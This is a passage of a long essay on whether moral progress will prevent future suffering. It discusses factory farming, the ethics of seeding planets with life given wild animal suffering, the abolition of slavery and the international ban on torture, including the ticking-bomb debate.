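On the gloomier reading, the pattern DiGiovanni saw in the Industrial Revolution has continued. Between 1970 and 2020, many countries abolished the death penalty, outlawed beating children and extended equal rights to more of their citizens. Over the same period, the number of land animals killed rose sevenfold. This increase did not require the people who ate them to become crueller. Antibiotics, cheap feed and automatic ventilation made it possible to keep animals in crowded sheds.

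Both views about substitutes have historical precedents. The United States had more than twenty million horses and mules around 1915 but only about three million by 1960, because cars and tractors did their work more cheaply. Kerosene replaced whale oil in lamps during the nineteenth century, but whalers killed nearly three million whales in the twentieth, far more than before, because steamships and explosive harpoons made whaling more efficient and manufacturers found new uses for the oil in margarine and soap. Plant-based meat so far makes up only about 1% of American retail meat sales. Singapore approved the sale of cultivated meat in 2020 and the United States in 2023, but Italy, Florida and Alabama have since banned it.

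The evidence so far supports the more pessimistic view. Laws have improved conditions for some farmed animals in rich countries, but the total number of farmed animals has kept growing, fastest among fish and shrimp, which have hardly any legal protection. Fifty years is a short record, though, and a substitute cheaper than chicken could change the trend quickly. It is harder to predict what would happen to wild animals carried to other planets, which people would not want to eat and would never see.

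### Seeding other planets

Directed panspermia is the deliberate seeding of lifeless planets with microbes. In *Developing Ecospheres on Transiently Habitable Planets* (2016), the physicist Claudius Gros worked out a version called the Genesis project. Animals took about four billion years to appear on Earth, but Gros expects many planets to stay habitable for only a few hundred million to two billion years, so animals would not have time to evolve there. He wants to give life on these planets a head start by sending the kinds of microbe that lived on Earth just before the Cambrian explosion, when most of the main groups of animals appeared.

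Powerful lasers would push a light robotic probe towards a planet within about 100 light years. The journey would take at least 1,000 to 10,000 years, and magnetic or electric sails would slow the probe as it arrived. It would study the planet from orbit, and its software would call off the mission if it detected higher forms of life. Otherwise, an on-board laboratory would build bacteria and more complex single-celled organisms from a databank of genomes, then drop them to the surface in tiny capsules, perhaps over several centuries. Photosynthesis would then have to add enough oxygen to the air for animals to live. Gros thinks this could take as little as 10 to 100 million years on a well-chosen planet but billions on most.

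He says that the project is not for human benefit. It is a one-shot, launch-and-forget mission, and there may be nobody left on Earth to receive the probe's reports. His discussion of ethics deals mainly with the microbes that might already live on the planet. He also asks whether it is right to start life somewhere that will soon become uninhabitable, and answers that death is as much a part of life as birth. This is a reasonable reply to the worry about how the animals' world will end, but he doesn't discuss how they would live before that.

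In *Sowing Seeds in the Cosmos*, Sandberg expects that small nations or wealthy individuals will soon be able to afford such missions, because spacecraft are getting cheaper and the cargo is microscopic. According to Centauri Dreams, a website about interstellar exploration, he and the ethicist Asher Soryl also considered a simpler design, a one-kilogram container of freeze-dried bacterial spores. Some of these could survive millions of years in space.

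### The case for doing it

*The Cosmic Significance of Directed Panspermia* (Sivula, 2022) gives the fullest defence of sending microbes to other planets. Earth will stay habitable for another 1 to 3.5 billion years, but some red dwarf stars can shine for trillions. If life is valuable in itself, and Earth is one of the few places that have any, then sending microbes elsewhere could preserve life for far longer. There may also be less time to act than the Sun's lifespan suggests, since humans are the only species on Earth able to do it and could destroy themselves within a few centuries.

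Sivula tests whether people value life for its own sake by adapting a thought experiment from the philosopher Richard Routley. The last person alive knows that everything else on Earth will die painlessly after her. She could save fragments of life with some effort, but she decides not to bother. Sivula thinks most of us feel that she has done wrong, although nobody is left for her to harm.

He adds an argument from moral uncertainty. Someone who values life might think that more of it is always better, that extra life adds less and less value, or that it makes no difference. Seeding planets is very good on the first view, somewhat good on the second, and merely a waste of money on the third, so a person unsure which is right should favour it.

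Others value intelligence more than life in general. A forum post, *does utilitarian longtermism imply directed panspermia*, recommends seeding other planets with life so that another intelligent species might evolve if humans wipe themselves out. On Earth, animals lived for more than 500 million years before humans appeared, and intelligence might take as long to evolve on a new planet.

### Hunger, disease and predation

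Sivula's argument from uncertainty works only if no plausible view counts extra life as bad. Many people think an animal's life can be bad for the animal, and if most of the animals on a seeded planet had such lives, the project could be worse than useless. He accepts this objection as the more serious of the two he considers. (The other is that Earth's microbes might destroy native life, which he thinks better instruments and a careful choice of planets could largely prevent.)

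The philosopher Oscar Horta, whom Sivula quotes, points out that most animals never reach adulthood and that "in most cases, their lives contain little more than suffering". People tend to picture wild animals as healthy adults, usually large ones. A bullfrog lays between 6,000 and 20,000 eggs in a season. If the number of bullfrogs stays the same, an average of two offspring per pair survive to replace their parents, so about 9,998 out of 10,000 eggs do not. Many die before they can feel anything, but the rest mostly starve or get eaten. The thesis *Wild animal suffering and human responsibility* describes the typical wild animal as one of dozens, hundreds or thousands of siblings, which gets no parental care and dies within hours or days of birth. Sandler and Palmer (2025) note in *The emerging movement against wild animal suffering* that conservationists have historically looked after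 species and ecosystems more than individuals.

O'Brien (2021), in *Directed Panspermia, Wild Animal Suffering, and the Ethics of World-Creation*, argues that suffering would probably prevail on a seeded planet, as it does on Earth, because natural selection favours scarcity and conflict wherever it operates. *The Animal Ethics of Spreading Life Off-Earth* adds that pain is useful because it teaches animals to avoid injury. There is also some evidence that punishment changes behaviour more effectively than reward.

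Whether suffering outweighs enjoyment in nature is much less certain than the bullfrog's eggs suggest. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng argued in 1995 that evolutionary theory predicts more suffering, but in 2019 he and Zach Groff found an error in his model and withdrew the conclusion. A simplified version of the model shows why the result is so delicate. Suppose an animal succeeds with probability *p* and feels enjoyment of intensity *E*, or fails and feels suffering of intensity *S*. To keep trying, it needs a fixed gap between the two, *E* + *S*. Suppose also that feelings use up energy and attention in proportion to the square of their intensity. The average amount used is then proportional to *pE*² + (1 − *p*)*S*², which is lowest when *pE* = (1 − *p*)*S*. At that point, average enjoyment equals average suffering, even if 999 out of every 1,000 animals fail, because the enjoyment of success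 is 999 times as intense as the suffering of failure.

If the cost grows with the cube instead, success feels only about 32 times as intense, and suffering outweighs enjoyment by about 32 to 1. If it grows more slowly than the square, enjoyment outweighs suffering. Nobody has measured these costs. The model may also underestimate suffering in nature, because an animal that is already dying has no future offspring to lose, so there is little selection pressure to limit its suffering in its last hours.

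Supporters of seeding could accept that nature is mostly miserable and still say that a galaxy with life is better as a whole than one without it. Sivula observes that this will persuade only someone who gives enormous weight to the existence of life. *The Animal Ethics of Spreading Life Off-Earth* finds it presumptuous to decide that other beings ought to live for a reason unrelated to how their lives feel to them.

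A common retort is that anyone who thinks wild animals are better off unborn should want to kill the ones on Earth. The same work replies that it can be wrong to conceive a child you intend to abandon, but it doesn't follow that anyone should kill orphans. Existing animals struggle to stay alive, and many reasons not to kill them don't apply to animals nobody has created.

### What consent and proportionality require

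The people who launched such a probe would not be torturers, because they would not intend the suffering. They could not consult the victims, who might not exist for hundreds of millions of years. On DeGrazia and Millum's account of harm, creating these animals would not harm them, because they would never have existed without the probe. Leslie Stephen's defence of eating bacon uses the same argument. But a farmer can let his sow out of her crate, while a launch-and-forget mission leaves nobody on the planet to feed an animal or treat its wounds.

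O'Brien bases an argument on this that doesn't depend on adding up pleasure and pain. He argues that creators have duties to the sentient beings they create, and that those who seed a planet cannot carry them out. His point resembles Shiffrin's about parents, though parents can at least compensate a child for some of the burdens they impose. DeGrazia and Millum hold people responsible for harm they fail to prevent only if they had a duty to prevent it. If O'Brien is right about the duty, distance doesn't excuse those who seed a planet, because they knew in advance that they could never help and so should not have started.

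One could reply that we don't know these animals would refuse. Centauri Dreams says that all life involves suffering and that we choose it anyway. But the people who say this survived childhood and are answering for themselves. If hypothetical consent means anything here, it must include tadpoles that starve within a week of hatching. A being that did not know which animal it would become might still accept the odds for the sake of the few long lives, but that is hard to believe given a bullfrog's chances of survival.

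Whether the potential harm is proportionate depends on the mission's purpose. Someone who values all life equally, including microbes, could do less harm by choosing planets that will become uninhabitable long before animals could evolve, or that will never have enough oxygen for them. Bacteria could flourish there with little risk of pain. The Genesis project, by contrast, aims to speed up evolution towards complex life. People who value only complex or sentient life can't use the safer method, so for them the outcome depends on whether animal lives are good on balance, which nobody knows.

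Terraforming, or altering a planet so that life from Earth can survive there, gives its planners more control. Settlers on Mars would need plants and microbes for air and food, but they wouldn't need foxes or frogs, and they would be there to deal with problems. Tomasik complains that proposals to create new ecosystems almost always ignore the feelings of the animals in them. He compares the planners' position to the old theological problem of why a good God would create so much cruelty in nature.

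The scale of the danger depends on how many planets people seed. One planet that repeated Earth's history would roughly double the suffering of wild animals to date. That would be dreadful, but Baumann requires an s-risk to exceed past suffering by several orders of magnitude. To reach that scale, people would probably have to seed thousands of planets, or a smaller number around the longest-lived stars. Gros expects up to a few dozen suitable planets within 100 light years, and animals might never evolve on most of them.

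### Waiting

Sivula concludes that humanity should abstain until research has settled more of these questions, and Soryl and Sandberg (2025) call for a temporary moratorium in *To seed or not to seed*. Sandberg says he and Soryl lean towards opposite sides, one valuing life for its own sake and the other caring about how living beings feel. They still agree on waiting, because seeding a planet is almost impossible to undo and waiting leaves the choice open.

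Centauri Dreams' *The Ethics of Directed Panspermia* mentions a "kill switch" that would destroy the introduced life if the planet turned out not to be barren. This might work in the early years. Once animals had evolved, using it would kill them all, and a genetic switch would probably no longer work after millions of years of mutation.

Delay also has drawbacks. Soryl and Sandberg calculate that the expansion of the universe carries about three galaxies a year permanently out of reach, along with perhaps a billion potentially habitable planets. But the philosopher Toby Ord estimates that about 20 billion galaxies are still reachable, so even a million years of debate would lose only about one in 7,000 of them. The stronger objection to waiting, from Sivula, is that humanity may not last long enough to send anything.

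A moratorium would need to bind private launchers as well as space agencies. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes governments responsible for what their citizens do in space and requires them to avoid harmful contamination of other worlds. That rule protects any native life and the scientists who want to study it. It doesn't cover animals that might later evolve on a planet that was lifeless when the probe arrived.

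## The abolition of slavery

Reformers have so far done little for farmed animals, but they did a great deal for enslaved people. Slavery is as old as recorded history. Greeks and Romans depended on it, Vikings raided for captives around the North Sea, and traders marched people across the Sahara until the early twentieth century. European and American ships carried about 12.5 million Africans towards the Americas, and nearly two million of them died on the way. The trade made many slave owners rich. If people could give up a practice so old and profitable, perhaps their descendants will also give up whatever causes vast suffering in the future.

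### The end of legal ownership

Enslaved people won the first lasting victory against slavery themselves. In 1791 they rose against their owners in Saint-Domingue, a French sugar colony in the Caribbean and the richest slave colony in the Americas. French officials there needed the rebels' help against Spain and Britain, so they declared the rebels free in 1793, and France abolished slavery in all its colonies the next year. Napoleon moved to restore it in 1802, but his army failed in Saint-Domingue, which became independent as Haiti in 1804. France later sent warships to demand that Haiti pay 150 million francs to compensate the former owners.

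The British Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807 and slavery in 1833. The 1833 act freed nearly 800,000 people from August 1834, but it left out some territories, including India. Most of those it freed still had to work without pay for several years under a system called apprenticeship, according to Full Fact's *This is what we know about the government loan*. Parliament ended apprenticeship in 1838.

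The act also gave the owners £20 million, which Quartz puts at 40% of the government's budget. This came to about 17 shillings for each person in the United Kingdom, more than most farm labourers earned in a week. Two bankers, Nathan Rothschild and Moses Montefiore, agreed to lend £15 million of it. The historian Kris Manjapra points out that the formerly enslaved people received nothing. According to The National Archives' *1833 Abolition of Slavery Act and compensation claims*, the government did not finish repaying the debt until 2015.

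France abolished slavery for a second time in 1848. The United States followed in 1865, after a civil war that killed more than 600,000 soldiers, and Brazil in 1888. Saudi Arabia abolished it in 1962. Mauritania was the last country to abolish slavery, in 1981, and it didn't make owning a slave a crime until 2007.

Monash University's *Major new database reveals slavery is still not illegal* reports that no country still allows legal ownership of people, but that in 2020 almost half had no law making it a crime to enslave someone. The Conversation's *Slavery is not a crime in almost half the countries*, written by the database's compilers, explains that criminal courts in those 94 countries cannot punish anyone for slavery itself, though they may be able to convict them of kidnapping or assault.

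The Thirteenth Amendment ended slavery in the United States except as punishment for a crime. Southern states soon began leasing prisoners to plantations, mines and railways. Most of these prisoners were Black, and many had been convicted of trivial offences such as vagrancy. A company that leased prisoners had less reason than a slave owner to keep them alive, because the state would replace any who died. Several states have removed similar exceptions from their constitutions, but California voters declined to do so in 2024, and the federal exception remains in force.

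### Whether slavery was dying anyway

Many people assume that slavery would have disappeared without the abolitionists because modern economies had no use for it. The historian Eric Williams gave the best-known economic explanation of abolition in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944). He argued that Britain's Caribbean colonies went into permanent decline after American independence, growing more sugar than they could sell, and that British industrialists, who were turning towards free trade, no longer wanted to subsidise them. If he was right, abolition gives us little reason to expect that people will end cruelties that are still profitable.

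The historian Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that British slavery was at the height of its potential when Parliament banned the trade. His trade figures show that the Caribbean colonies' share of British commerce peaked in the early nineteenth century and began its long decline only after planters had lost their supply of African labour. In The New York Review of Books, the historian David Brion Davis summarised David Eltis's later evidence that slavery became even more valuable to the Atlantic economy after 1807, as demand for sugar, coffee and cotton soared. Planters in Cuba and Brazil kept buying captives, while British planters ran short of workers and eventually brought in hundreds of thousands of indentured labourers from India.

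In a 2012 exchange in The New York Review of Books, the economic historian Barbara Solow defended Williams, citing research by David Beck Ryden showing that London's warehouses were full of unsaleable sugar before the 1807 ban and that planters were begging Parliament for help. Davis answered that Ryden had often ignored how the war with Napoleon affected exports, and that Britain was supplying a larger share of the Atlantic market in 1806 and 1807 than ever before. Even if Ryden is right, a temporary glut explains at most why the planters were weak in 1807, not why taxpayers spent £20 million on emancipation a generation later, or another £12 million trying to suppress other countries' slave trades.

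*Slavery and British Industrialisation* describes a revival of support for Williams among historians of the United States. Much of this interest is in his other claim, that slavery helped to finance the Industrial Revolution. That could be true even if slavery was thriving when Parliament abolished it.

Eltis offers a subtler economic explanation. By the late eighteenth century, British employers were learning that people would work hard for wages they could spend on sugar, tobacco and cotton clothes. Free labour came to seem normal and forced labour backward. On this view, industrial growth might have turned people against slavery even while it remained profitable. But industrial growth did not prevent Nazi Germany from using about 12 million foreigners as forced labourers, so it can't be much of a safeguard by itself.

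### The American Revolution and the abolitionists

In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, an interview about his research on the British abolition movement, Christopher Leslie Brown says that people had always been able to see that slavery was wrong. Nearly every moral tradition called it unnatural. Eighteenth-century Britons who learned about the slave trade were often horrified but carried on as before. Brown compares them to people today who know that eating meat is cruel and eat it anyway.

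He thinks the American Revolution made the difference by turning slavery into a political issue. American patriots blamed British merchants for the slave trade, and the British blamed American planters. After the war, various groups found that opposing the trade also served other purposes. Quakers could use it to show how they differed from other Christians, and Thomas Clarkson, who was in his twenties and became one of the movement's leaders, hoped to make his name. The campaign grew quickly. By Drescher's count, two-thirds of the eligible men in Manchester signed a petition against the trade in December 1787. In 1833 almost 1.5 million people signed petitions for emancipation, including 187,000 women whose signatures filled a roll nearly half a mile long.

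After Napoleon's defeat, Britain used its navy and diplomats to press other countries to follow. The immediate results were modest. Traders landed about 2.25 million Africans in the Americas between 1811 and 1860, and Eltis estimates that without British pressure the number would have been only about 290,000 higher. Davis thinks this understates how much British policy encouraged abolition elsewhere in the long term. Brown goes further, saying that no country abolished slavery independently of Britain's example or force. Haiti is an exception, and several northern American states had also begun to abolish slavery before 1807. Still, if most later abolitions owed something to Britain, they are not independent evidence that societies tend to reject slavery, and they give much less reason for confidence than dozens of separate abolitions would.

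Earlier attempts had been narrow or short-lived. The Chinese emperor Wang Mang banned the sale of slaves in AD 9 but lifted the ban three years later. In the sixteenth century, the friar Bartolomé de las Casas challenged the enslavement of Native Americans. But Brown told the podcast host Rob Wiblin that there was no movement to end slavery everywhere before the eighteenth century.

In the same conversation, Brown described the changes of the nineteenth century as "very unlikely". He is more cautious in *Making Sense of Moral Change*. There he denies that worldwide abolition was inevitable, but doesn't call it unlikely, and says slavery could have lasted well into the twentieth century. We can't test these claims directly. A hundred-year delay in abolition would matter much less for the very long term than a delay during which slavery became permanent.

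The philosopher William MacAskill worries about that second possibility. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), he uses Brown's work to argue that values are less stable than they look and that today's values could soon become fixed. He calls this lock-in, meaning entry into a state that lasts a very long time or for ever. If a single government had ruled the world in 1700 and been able to preserve its values indefinitely, slavery would probably still be legal.

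Wyman-McCarthy (2023), in *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future*, points out that Brown emphasises how unusual the moment was, while MacAskill emphasises activists' choices. On Brown's view, a campaigner could act too early to succeed. MacAskill's hero is Benjamin Lay, a Quaker who spent decades denouncing slave owners, sometimes with theatrical stunts. Lay died in 1759, nearly thirty years before the national campaign began.

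Logos' *What We Owe the Past* accuses MacAskill of caricaturing Williams and misusing the Marxist historian Robin Blackburn, who described his findings as consistent with a strong version of Williams's thesis. But Blackburn wrote this in a history of how Europeans built up colonial slavery between 1492 and 1800, before Britain abolished it. Davis lists him among the historians who reject the idea that slavery was in decline, so MacAskill's use of him seems fair.

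Schliesser (2022), in *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)*, makes the more serious criticism that MacAskill credits moral change with ending slavery and neglects revolution, war and the payments to slave owners. MacAskill's book offers a partial answer. He was looking for what was surprising, and he was more surprised that some of those who benefited from slavery turned against it than that enslaved people resisted, which he thought was to be expected. That focus is reasonable for his purpose, but it leaves out much of what we would need to know to predict whether future victims will be freed.

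### What enslaved people did for themselves

Enslaved people ran away, killed their owners and founded free settlements in the hills and forests. Owners punished disobedience by cutting off ears and arms, and Brown finds it extraordinary that there were any rebellions.

Some enslaved people changed the law or public opinion themselves. James Somerset escaped from his owner in London in 1771, and after his recapture a judge ruled that nobody could force him onto a ship bound for Jamaica. Olaudah Equiano, who had bought his own freedom, published a best-selling account of his life in 1789. In Jamaica, as many as 60,000 people joined a rebellion at Christmas 1831. Soldiers crushed it within weeks and the authorities executed more than 300 people, but the rebellion persuaded many in Britain that keeping slavery would mean more bloodshed. Parliament passed the abolition act less than two years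 later. During the American Civil War, about 180,000 Black soldiers, most of them formerly enslaved, fought for the Union.

Rebellion by itself seldom ended slavery. The Haitians succeeded during a revolution in France and a war between European empires, and planters in Cuba and Brazil then bought more captives to supply the markets Haiti had lost. But resistance made slavery more expensive and dangerous, and made it harder for owners to claim that the people they held were content.

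### Modern slavery

Despite abolition, 49.6 million people, or about one in 160, were in modern slavery on any given day in 2021, according to Walk Free's *Global Estimates of Modern Slavery*, produced with two United Nations agencies. Of these, 27.6 million were in forced labour, some of it imposed by governments, and 22 million were in forced marriages. The Standard's *269,000 Kenyans estimated to be living in modern slavery* (2026) still uses this estimate.

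People are hard to count when someone is trying to hide them. Walk Free says no single source was reliable enough, so the researchers combined household surveys with records of trafficking victims. At the Nairobi forum, Bukeni Waruzi of the campaign group Free the Slaves said the total was probably too low because many victims never appear in statistics.

Others object to the label. In 2014 the legal scholar Janie Chuang criticised what she called "exploitation creep", the tendency to describe more and more kinds of abuse as trafficking or slavery. A woman whose family forces her to marry suffers a grave wrong, but her position differs from that of a Jamaican field hand whose owner could sell her children. The definition also affects the trend. The total rose by about ten million in five years, but Freedom Collaborative's *The number of people in modern slavery has increased to 50 million*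 attributes only 2.7 million of this to forced labour, so most of the increase was in forced marriage.

Abolition achieved a great deal without ending slavery. In Jamaica before 1834, more than four in five people were enslaved, and the courts upheld their owners' rights. Today slaveholders usually have to hide what they do, as do governments that have banned torture but still practise it.

### Victims who cannot rebel

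The British campaign's best-known image shows a kneeling man in chains above the words "Am I Not a Man and a Brother?" British readers could recognise themselves in him because he had a language, a family and a fear of pain much like their own. This recognition was limited. Brown says that almost all the white abolitionists believed in racial inferiority and hardly ever asked enslaved people what they wanted. Still, it was more recognition than most people give animals such as chickens. Animals cannot write memoirs or organise revolts, as enslaved people did, and a digital worker might be able to say only what its owner had designed it to say.

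Victims can gain protection without fighting for it themselves. Most societies now punish people who abuse infants, although infants have never rebelled. But every adult was once an infant, and most infants have parents to speak for them. Neither is true of an animal on a distant planet or a mind running on a stranger's computer.

Distance was already a problem for the abolitionists. Wyman-McCarthy explains that Britons thought of the colonies as "beyond the line", where they expected violence and tolerated it because they didn't have to see it. Campaigners printed a diagram of a slave ship, the *Brookes*, with 454 people packed into its hold, and Clarkson said it horrified everyone who saw it. Pictures of other victims might have a similar effect, provided people believe those victims can suffer. Enforcement would be harder in space. British warships could reach Brazil in weeks, but DiGiovanni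 warns that the vast distances between civilisations in space could make it much harder for them to coordinate.

Abolition was also easier because slave owners were a small minority in Britain. Researchers at University College London have documented compensation awards to 46,000 of them, few enough for a population of 24 million to buy out. A buyout would be much harder for a practice that benefits nearly everyone, such as producing cheap meat.

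## The legal ban on torture

Governments once used torture as openly as they protected slavery. From the thirteenth century to the eighteenth, courts in much of continental Europe tortured suspects under written rules, with a judge present and a clerk taking notes. In *Liberalism, Torture, and the Ticking Bomb*, Luban (2005) follows the legal historian John Langbein in attributing this to the law of evidence, which let courts convict someone of a serious crime only on a confession or the testimony of several eyewitnesses. This protected people from weak accusations, but few murders have witnesses, so a judge with strong circumstantial evidence and no confession had a reason to torture the suspect. The suspect had to repeat the confession later without torture, but anyone who withdrew it risked being tortured again.

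The Milanese jurist Cesare Beccaria attacked torture in *On Crimes and Punishments* (1764). He argued that if a court knows a man is guilty, it doesn't need his confession, and if it doesn't know, it may be tormenting an innocent man. He added that torture mostly tests toughness, since a strong criminal holds out and goes free while a frail innocent person confesses. He suggested sarcastically that a mathematician could do the judge's job by calculating from a person's muscles and nerves how much pain would make him confess to a given crime.

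Prussia had already restricted torture in 1740 and abolished it in 1754. Austria followed in 1776 and France in the 1780s, while a few small German and Swiss states kept it into the nineteenth century. Since Prussia acted before Beccaria wrote, his book can't be the whole explanation. Langbein argues that torture ended because judges had begun to convict people on other kinds of evidence and no longer needed confessions. The philosopher Michel Foucault also doubted that kindness had much to do with the end of torture as a punishment. As Luban summarises him, authorities facing more theft wanted milder penalties that courts would impose reliably, because a hideous punishment tempts people to show mercy.

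*The Prohibition of Torture and Ill-Treatment under International Law* (Casey-Maslen) reports that Victor Hugo claimed in 1874 that torture had ceased to exist. At best, that was true of European statutes. In 1855 a commission had found that police and tax officials in British-ruled Madras were torturing peasants to make them pay. Yet *Torture and Positive Law* (Waldron, 2004) notes that in 1907 the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* still described torture as a subject of purely historical interest in Europe. Twentieth-century secret police revived torture, and French soldiers used it on a large scale in Algeria in the 1950s.

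### What the Convention forbids

After the Second World War, governments banned torture again, by international agreement. Mayerfeld notes that the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 presents the ban as a moral demand that comes before any law. In 1949, when European governments were drafting their own human rights convention, a British delegate named Cocks proposed a statement that it would be better for society to perish than to permit torture. According to Waldron, the other delegates applauded him but did not include his statement in the convention.

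The main treaty is the United Nations' *Convention against Torture and Other Cruel, Inhuman or Degrading Treatment or Punishment* (1984), which 175 states had joined by January 2025. Article 1 defines torture as severe physical or mental pain or suffering intentionally inflicted on a person, for a purpose such as getting information, punishing, intimidating or discriminating, and with at least the acquiescence of a public official. The definition excludes pain that arises only from lawful sanctions. The Association for the Prevention of Torture, a campaign group, stresses that an act must meet every element of the definition to be torture in law.

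In a settlement near another star, the governor's interrogators might stimulate a captured rebel's nerves until she names her friends. This would be torture under the Convention, if it still applied there. But small changes to the case can take it outside the Convention's definition.

The pain might be too mild to count as torture, for instance, and lawyers disagree about how bad it has to be. In August 2002 Jay Bybee, a senior lawyer in the US Justice Department, signed a memo that set the threshold at the kind of pain that accompanies organ failure or death. Waldron shows that Bybee took this test from a health-care statute, which uses it to define a medical emergency. The European Court of Human Rights also set a high threshold in the 1970s, when it considered how British interrogators had treated suspects in Northern Ireland. They had used hoods, loud noise and stress positions, and had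 deprived the men of sleep, food and water. The judges called this inhuman and degrading, but not torture. European law absolutely forbids inhuman and degrading treatment as well as torture, which Bybee failed to mention. The number of victims doesn't matter under any of these tests, so a trillion settlers with nagging headaches would not be victims of torture.

It would also not be torture if thousands of settlers slowly suffocated because the governor had bought cheap air filters. The definition requires intention, so it excludes suffering caused as a side effect. This requirement probably excludes more of the likely suffering than any other part of the definition.

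A guard who uses the nerve machine because he enjoys the screams is a harder case. Casey-Maslen excludes sadism, because he thinks torture is pain inflicted for some further purpose. Luban regards a victor's pleasure in humiliating his captives as the typical case of torture. The list of purposes in Article 1 opens with the words "such purposes as", so it isn't complete, and a court might find that the guard also wanted to intimidate. If it didn't, Article 16 would still require governments to prevent other cruel treatment by officials, though only some of the Convention's duties apply to such treatment. National laws can be much narrower. In China, the crime of torture covers only the extraction of confessions.

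If a mining company owned the settlement and there were no government, the interrogators would be private employees. The Convention would then apply only if a state knowingly let them carry on, or if the company was itself acting as a government. In 1999 the UN's Committee against Torture accepted that armed clans in Mogadishu counted as officials because they were acting as a government while Somalia had no central one. A kidnapper or a violent husband would not count as an official. Matt, who breaks Greta's will in *Black Mirror*, would not count either, although his treatment of her fits the philosophers' definition of torture.

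The settlement's legislature could also make an hour of nerve stimulation the penalty for tax evasion. Read literally, the exception for lawful sanctions would allow this, and the crueller a legislature's penalties were, the more the exception would permit. Nigel Rodley, then the UN's special rapporteur on torture, argued in 1997 that the exception covers only penalties that the international community widely accepts, such as imprisonment. His reading works as long as there is an international community whose opinion matters. It doesn't settle how long a prison term can be before it becomes inhuman, which the section on thousand-year sentences discusses.

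Article 1 protects only a "person", so an animal cannot be a victim. In a talk at the Oxford Institute for Ethics, Law and Armed Conflict, Luban argued that pain alone doesn't explain what is special about torture. He was responding to the thought that torturing a dog is wrong for most of the same reasons as torturing a human. He defines torture as a display of unlimited power over someone helpless, which the torturer intends the victim to recognise as such. His definition would cover Matt, who holds no public office, but not a farmer with a shed full of hens. No court has yet had to decide whether a digital mind could be a person under Article 1.

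### The ticking bomb

Article 2 rules out war, political instability or any other emergency as a justification for torture. But the captured rebel might have planted a bomb that will kill thousands. Jeremy Bentham considered a similar case two centuries ago, in which torturing one criminal would rescue a hundred innocent people from torture elsewhere. Waldron discusses Harvard law professor Alan Dershowitz's suggestion that judges might issue warrants for non-lethal torture, such as pushing a sterilised needle under the fingernails.

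Real emergencies are usually smaller. Seumas Miller's *Torture*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a case from a former Australian police officer. On a very hot day, a man stole a car with a three-year-old boy asleep in the back and then abandoned it. The police caught him with property from the car in his pockets, but he denied everything. They beat him until he told them where the car was, and they found the boy dehydrated but alive.

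Miller thinks the beating had a substantial moral justification. Most people accept killing in self-defence, and a short period of torture can be less bad than death, so he finds it hard to see how torture could be wrong in every possible case. Steinhoff's *Torture* (2006) argues that torture is easier to justify than most philosophers admit. Steinhoff later answered the complaint that torture often fails. In the example given by Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *On the Ethics of Torture*, a woman whose only weapon is a sharp pencil may still use it against a rapist. Miller accepts that torture can be justified in rare cases but rejects the comparison with self-defence, because killing an attacker removes the threat, whereas torture at best produces information that someone else may be able to use.

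Shue (1978) argues in *Torture* that torture is in one respect worse than killing in combat, because its victim is defenceless. Even if a rebel can end her pain by talking, an innocent suspect has nothing to tell, and her interrogators may not know that she is innocent. Shue concedes that he sees no way to deny that torture would be permissible in a perfect ticking-bomb case, but he thinks that such cases almost never arise and that torture spreads once a government allows it.

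Luban illustrates the first of these points with a case from 1995, when Philippine police tortured a Pakistani bomb-maker for weeks and got information that helped to prevent an al-Qaeda plot to blow up eleven airliners. They nearly killed him before he talked, and they didn't know of any such plot when they started, so the success of the torture can't justify their decision to use it. Luban then asks whether officials, if they may go by the odds instead, may torture nine people for a 1% chance of saving a thousand lives, which is worth ten lives on average.

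This reasoning gets worse as populations grow. In a civilisation of 10^16 people, a one-in-a-billion chance of saving everyone equals ten million lives saved on average. Almost any suspicion could then justify almost any amount of torture. Luban points out that the same arithmetic extends to torturing suspects' children.

He also objects that the ticking-bomb story treats torture as a single desperate act, when a government that wants the option needs rules, doctors and trained interrogators. The doctors and interrogators tend to find more and more uses for their skills. By his account, Israeli interrogators were torturing two-thirds of their Palestinian captives when Israel's Supreme Court intervened in 1999. Many of the Argentine officers who tortured prisoners during the Dirty War of the 1970s had qualms at first but lost them by the end.

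None of this fits the stolen car case very well, since the police there knew they had the right man and needed no special training to hit him. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Miller responds by separating morality from law. He gives the example of shipwrecked sailors who killed and ate a cabin boy. An English court convicted them of murder and the authorities then reduced their sentence, but nobody suggested adding an exception to the law. In the same way, a police officer might do the right thing by torturing someone and still deserve a trial.

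In 2002 Wolfgang Daschner, the deputy police chief of Frankfurt, ordered an officer to threaten a kidnapper with severe pain unless he said where he had hidden an eleven-year-old boy. The kidnapper told them, but the boy was already dead. A court convicted Daschner but gave him only a suspended fine. In 2010 the European Court of Human Rights held that this was too lenient to deter others. If officers come to expect such leniency, they may treat it as permission.

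### Absolute law without absolute morality

Waldron shares Shue's fear of abuse and thinks it supports an absolute legal rule even if philosophers can't defend an absolute moral one. He adds that the ban stands for a wider commitment to keep law separate from brutality. If courts sometimes enforced claims based on fraud, lawyers could no longer tell people that the law never assists fraud, and many other rules would weaken. He expects legal torture to do similar damage to criminal law and human rights law.

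*Reflections on Waldron's Archetypes* objects that this argument makes a real difference only if "brutality" has a broad meaning. In *Professor Waldron Goes to Washington*, Mendus (2012) thinks that Waldron's case for absolutism depends either on religious conviction or on considerations that support only a kind of utilitarianism.

*A Utilitarian Account of Article 3 ECHR* explains how a utilitarian, who judges acts by their consequences, could support the European ban on torture, which allows no exceptions. People who tried to calculate the effects of everything they did would often get it wrong, so they do better to live by firm principles that have good results when widely accepted. When nobody can work out which option is best because the distant consequences are unknowable, a utilitarian may simply choose to adopt an absolute principle.

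This argument is ingenious, but the ticking-bomb story stipulates the consequences, or at least the important ones, so the argument is weakest in the case that troubles people most. It works better as a defence of the law, since legislators have to make one rule for thousands of officers and can't know what each will face. In *Torture in Principle and in Practice*, McMahan (2008) also opposes torture, but he finds an absolutist case against it implausible and thinks vague appeals to human dignity don't help.

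### Who still tortures

Nobody knows how many people governments torture each year. Amnesty International said in 2014 that it had reported torture or other ill-treatment in 141 countries over the previous five years. That figure counts a country with one documented case the same as a country with thousands. The World Organisation Against Torture launched a Global Torture Index in 2025, covering 26 countries. It rates the risk of torture based on evidence about policing, detention, impunity and other factors, but doesn't count victims. It rated India, which has signed but not ratified the Convention, as high-risk. More direct evidence comes from UN monitors who interviewed Ukrainian prisoners of war after their release. More than nine in ten described torture in Russian captivity.

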